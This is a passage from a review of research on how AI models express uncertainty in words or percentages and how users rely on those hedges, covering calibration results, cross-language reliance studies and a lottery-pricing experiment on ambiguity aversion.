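| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

Three hedges closed between a third and two-thirds of the AUROC gap between readers and the model. The hedges were ordinary words and readers had no phrase table, so people can use even a coarse verbal scale if the model's estimate is good. Readers never saw the model's probability as a number, so the experiment can't show whether percentages would have closed more of the gap.

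Different people saw the same answer with different hedges, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the hedge fitted the model's probability, so no reader used a system with matched hedges. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to probabilities up to 0.65 and "sure" to those above 0.75. They chose these cut-offs to get the best scores on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and ECE was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

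Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but not better at spotting errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the hedge and the answer. If a model learns to hedge within long, fluent paragraphs, the length may therefore offset some of the doubt the hedges express. Length would also confound a study that compared a bare percentage with a hedge inside an explanation.

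Matching the hedges to the model's probability improved people's beliefs, but it did not make the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

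Kim's participants could search the web themselves. Those who saw first-person hedges reported doing so on 34% of the questions where the AI hedged and 23% of those where it did not. Hedges seem to improve decisions mainly when the reader can look something up or ask somebody else. The same should apply to percentages, since a reader who learns that an answer has a 40% chance of being right still doesn't know the right answer.

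The quality of the estimate matters more than how doubtful the wording sounds. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, 210 people judged an AI's messages about placing puzzle pieces. Some hedges were placed with knowledge of the AI's errors, and others were based on the model's own uncertainty. The two kinds sounded about equally unsure, with apparent confidence of 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, respectively. But people rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones with the first kind, and only 8.8 points higher with the second.

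### Reliance on a phrase in four languages

Some experiments measure reliance by letting people choose between accepting an answer and looking it up. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance for individual English phrases, ranging from 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 96% for "I am certain it's". Phrases that sound almost interchangeable gave different results: 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

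Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task with 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", in each of their two languages. Each question came with the start of a model's reply, which broke off before the answer ("I think it's..."), so people could judge the reply only by its wording.

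People relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. The comparison is between the same people in two languages, so personality or general trust in AI can't explain the difference. Japanese speakers routinely use weak hedges, so readers who expect them may not take them as a sign of much doubt.

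When developers translate a phrase table, a Japanese hedge with the right dictionary meaning may not make users check an answer as often as the English one does. Percentages might affect users more consistently across languages, but Rathi and colleagues tested only words. They also didn't measure decision accuracy, because the participants never answered the questions themselves.

The researchers estimated the risk of a user accepting a confidently worded wrong answer. They multiplied users' reliance on confidently worded answers by the share of such answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. These figures don't show how often a Japanese user would accept a wrong answer overall, because they exclude answers without confident wording, and GPT-4o used weak hedges in 59% of its Japanese answers.

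### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Chaudhry and colleagues chose hedges for Gemini partly because people find them more intuitive than numbers, and Kim and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying them. Most of Warren's interviewees, however, preferred percentages. A possible explanation from research on human advisers is the "preference paradox" that Erev and Cohen described in 1990, in which people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers.

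People like to speak in vague words, which help them keep their credibility after a wrong forecast, but as listeners they value the precision of numbers (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025, *Words or Numbers?*). A chatbot's user is usually the listener, so evidence that people like to speak in hedges is a poor reason to train a model to use them. Models trained on human text learn mostly from speakers, which may be one reason they hedge in words.

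The format listeners prefer may still differ from the one that helps them decide. Bodenberger and Thommes asked 200 people in the UK to price lottery tickets that could win 200 pence. Fifty-one people saw the chance of winning as a percentage (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99%). The other 149 saw a phrase from the IPCC's scale, such as "likely" in place of 75%, and later gave the number they took each phrase to mean.

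Each person named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. This procedure rewards honest prices. If a ticket is worth $v$ pence to its owner and the owner asks for $r$, the average payoff is

$$\frac{1}{200}\left(rv + \int_r^{200} b\,db\right)$$

where $b$ is the offer. The payoff is highest when $r = v$. Somebody who cares only about the average winnings should therefore ask 150 pence for a ticket with a 75% chance.

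People asked for an average of 154 pence when they saw "75%" and 140 pence when they saw "likely". Among people who took "likely" to mean 75% to 80%, the price was still 23 pence lower than for the percentage, after adjusting for age, gender and other differences, so misreading the phrase doesn't explain the gap. "About as likely as not" also lowered the price by 14 pence compared with "50%". The other three phrases made no significant difference.

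The likely cause is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. A reader who guesses that "likely" means 75% values the ticket less because the guess could be wrong. If that is the cause, even a perfect phrase table would not make a hedge equivalent to its number. Printing the number beside the hedge, as in the mixed format that worked for IPCC reports, might remove the ambiguity, but the experiment didn't test that format.

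Some of the prices suggest that people found the task hard. Both groups asked about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which was worth 2 pence on average. Percentages also did not always lead to prices closer to the ticket's value. For a ticket with even odds, worth 100 pence, people who saw the odds in words asked 109 pence on average, and those who saw a percentage asked 120. The percentage group had only 51 people.

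People valued the lottery tickets less when the odds were given in words, whereas participants in Warren's experiment trusted percentages less than labels. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the lottery's 75% was the tickets' true odds, and stating it removed all doubt about them. Users have to decide what a chatbot's 85% measures and whether to believe it, since it is the model's own estimate.
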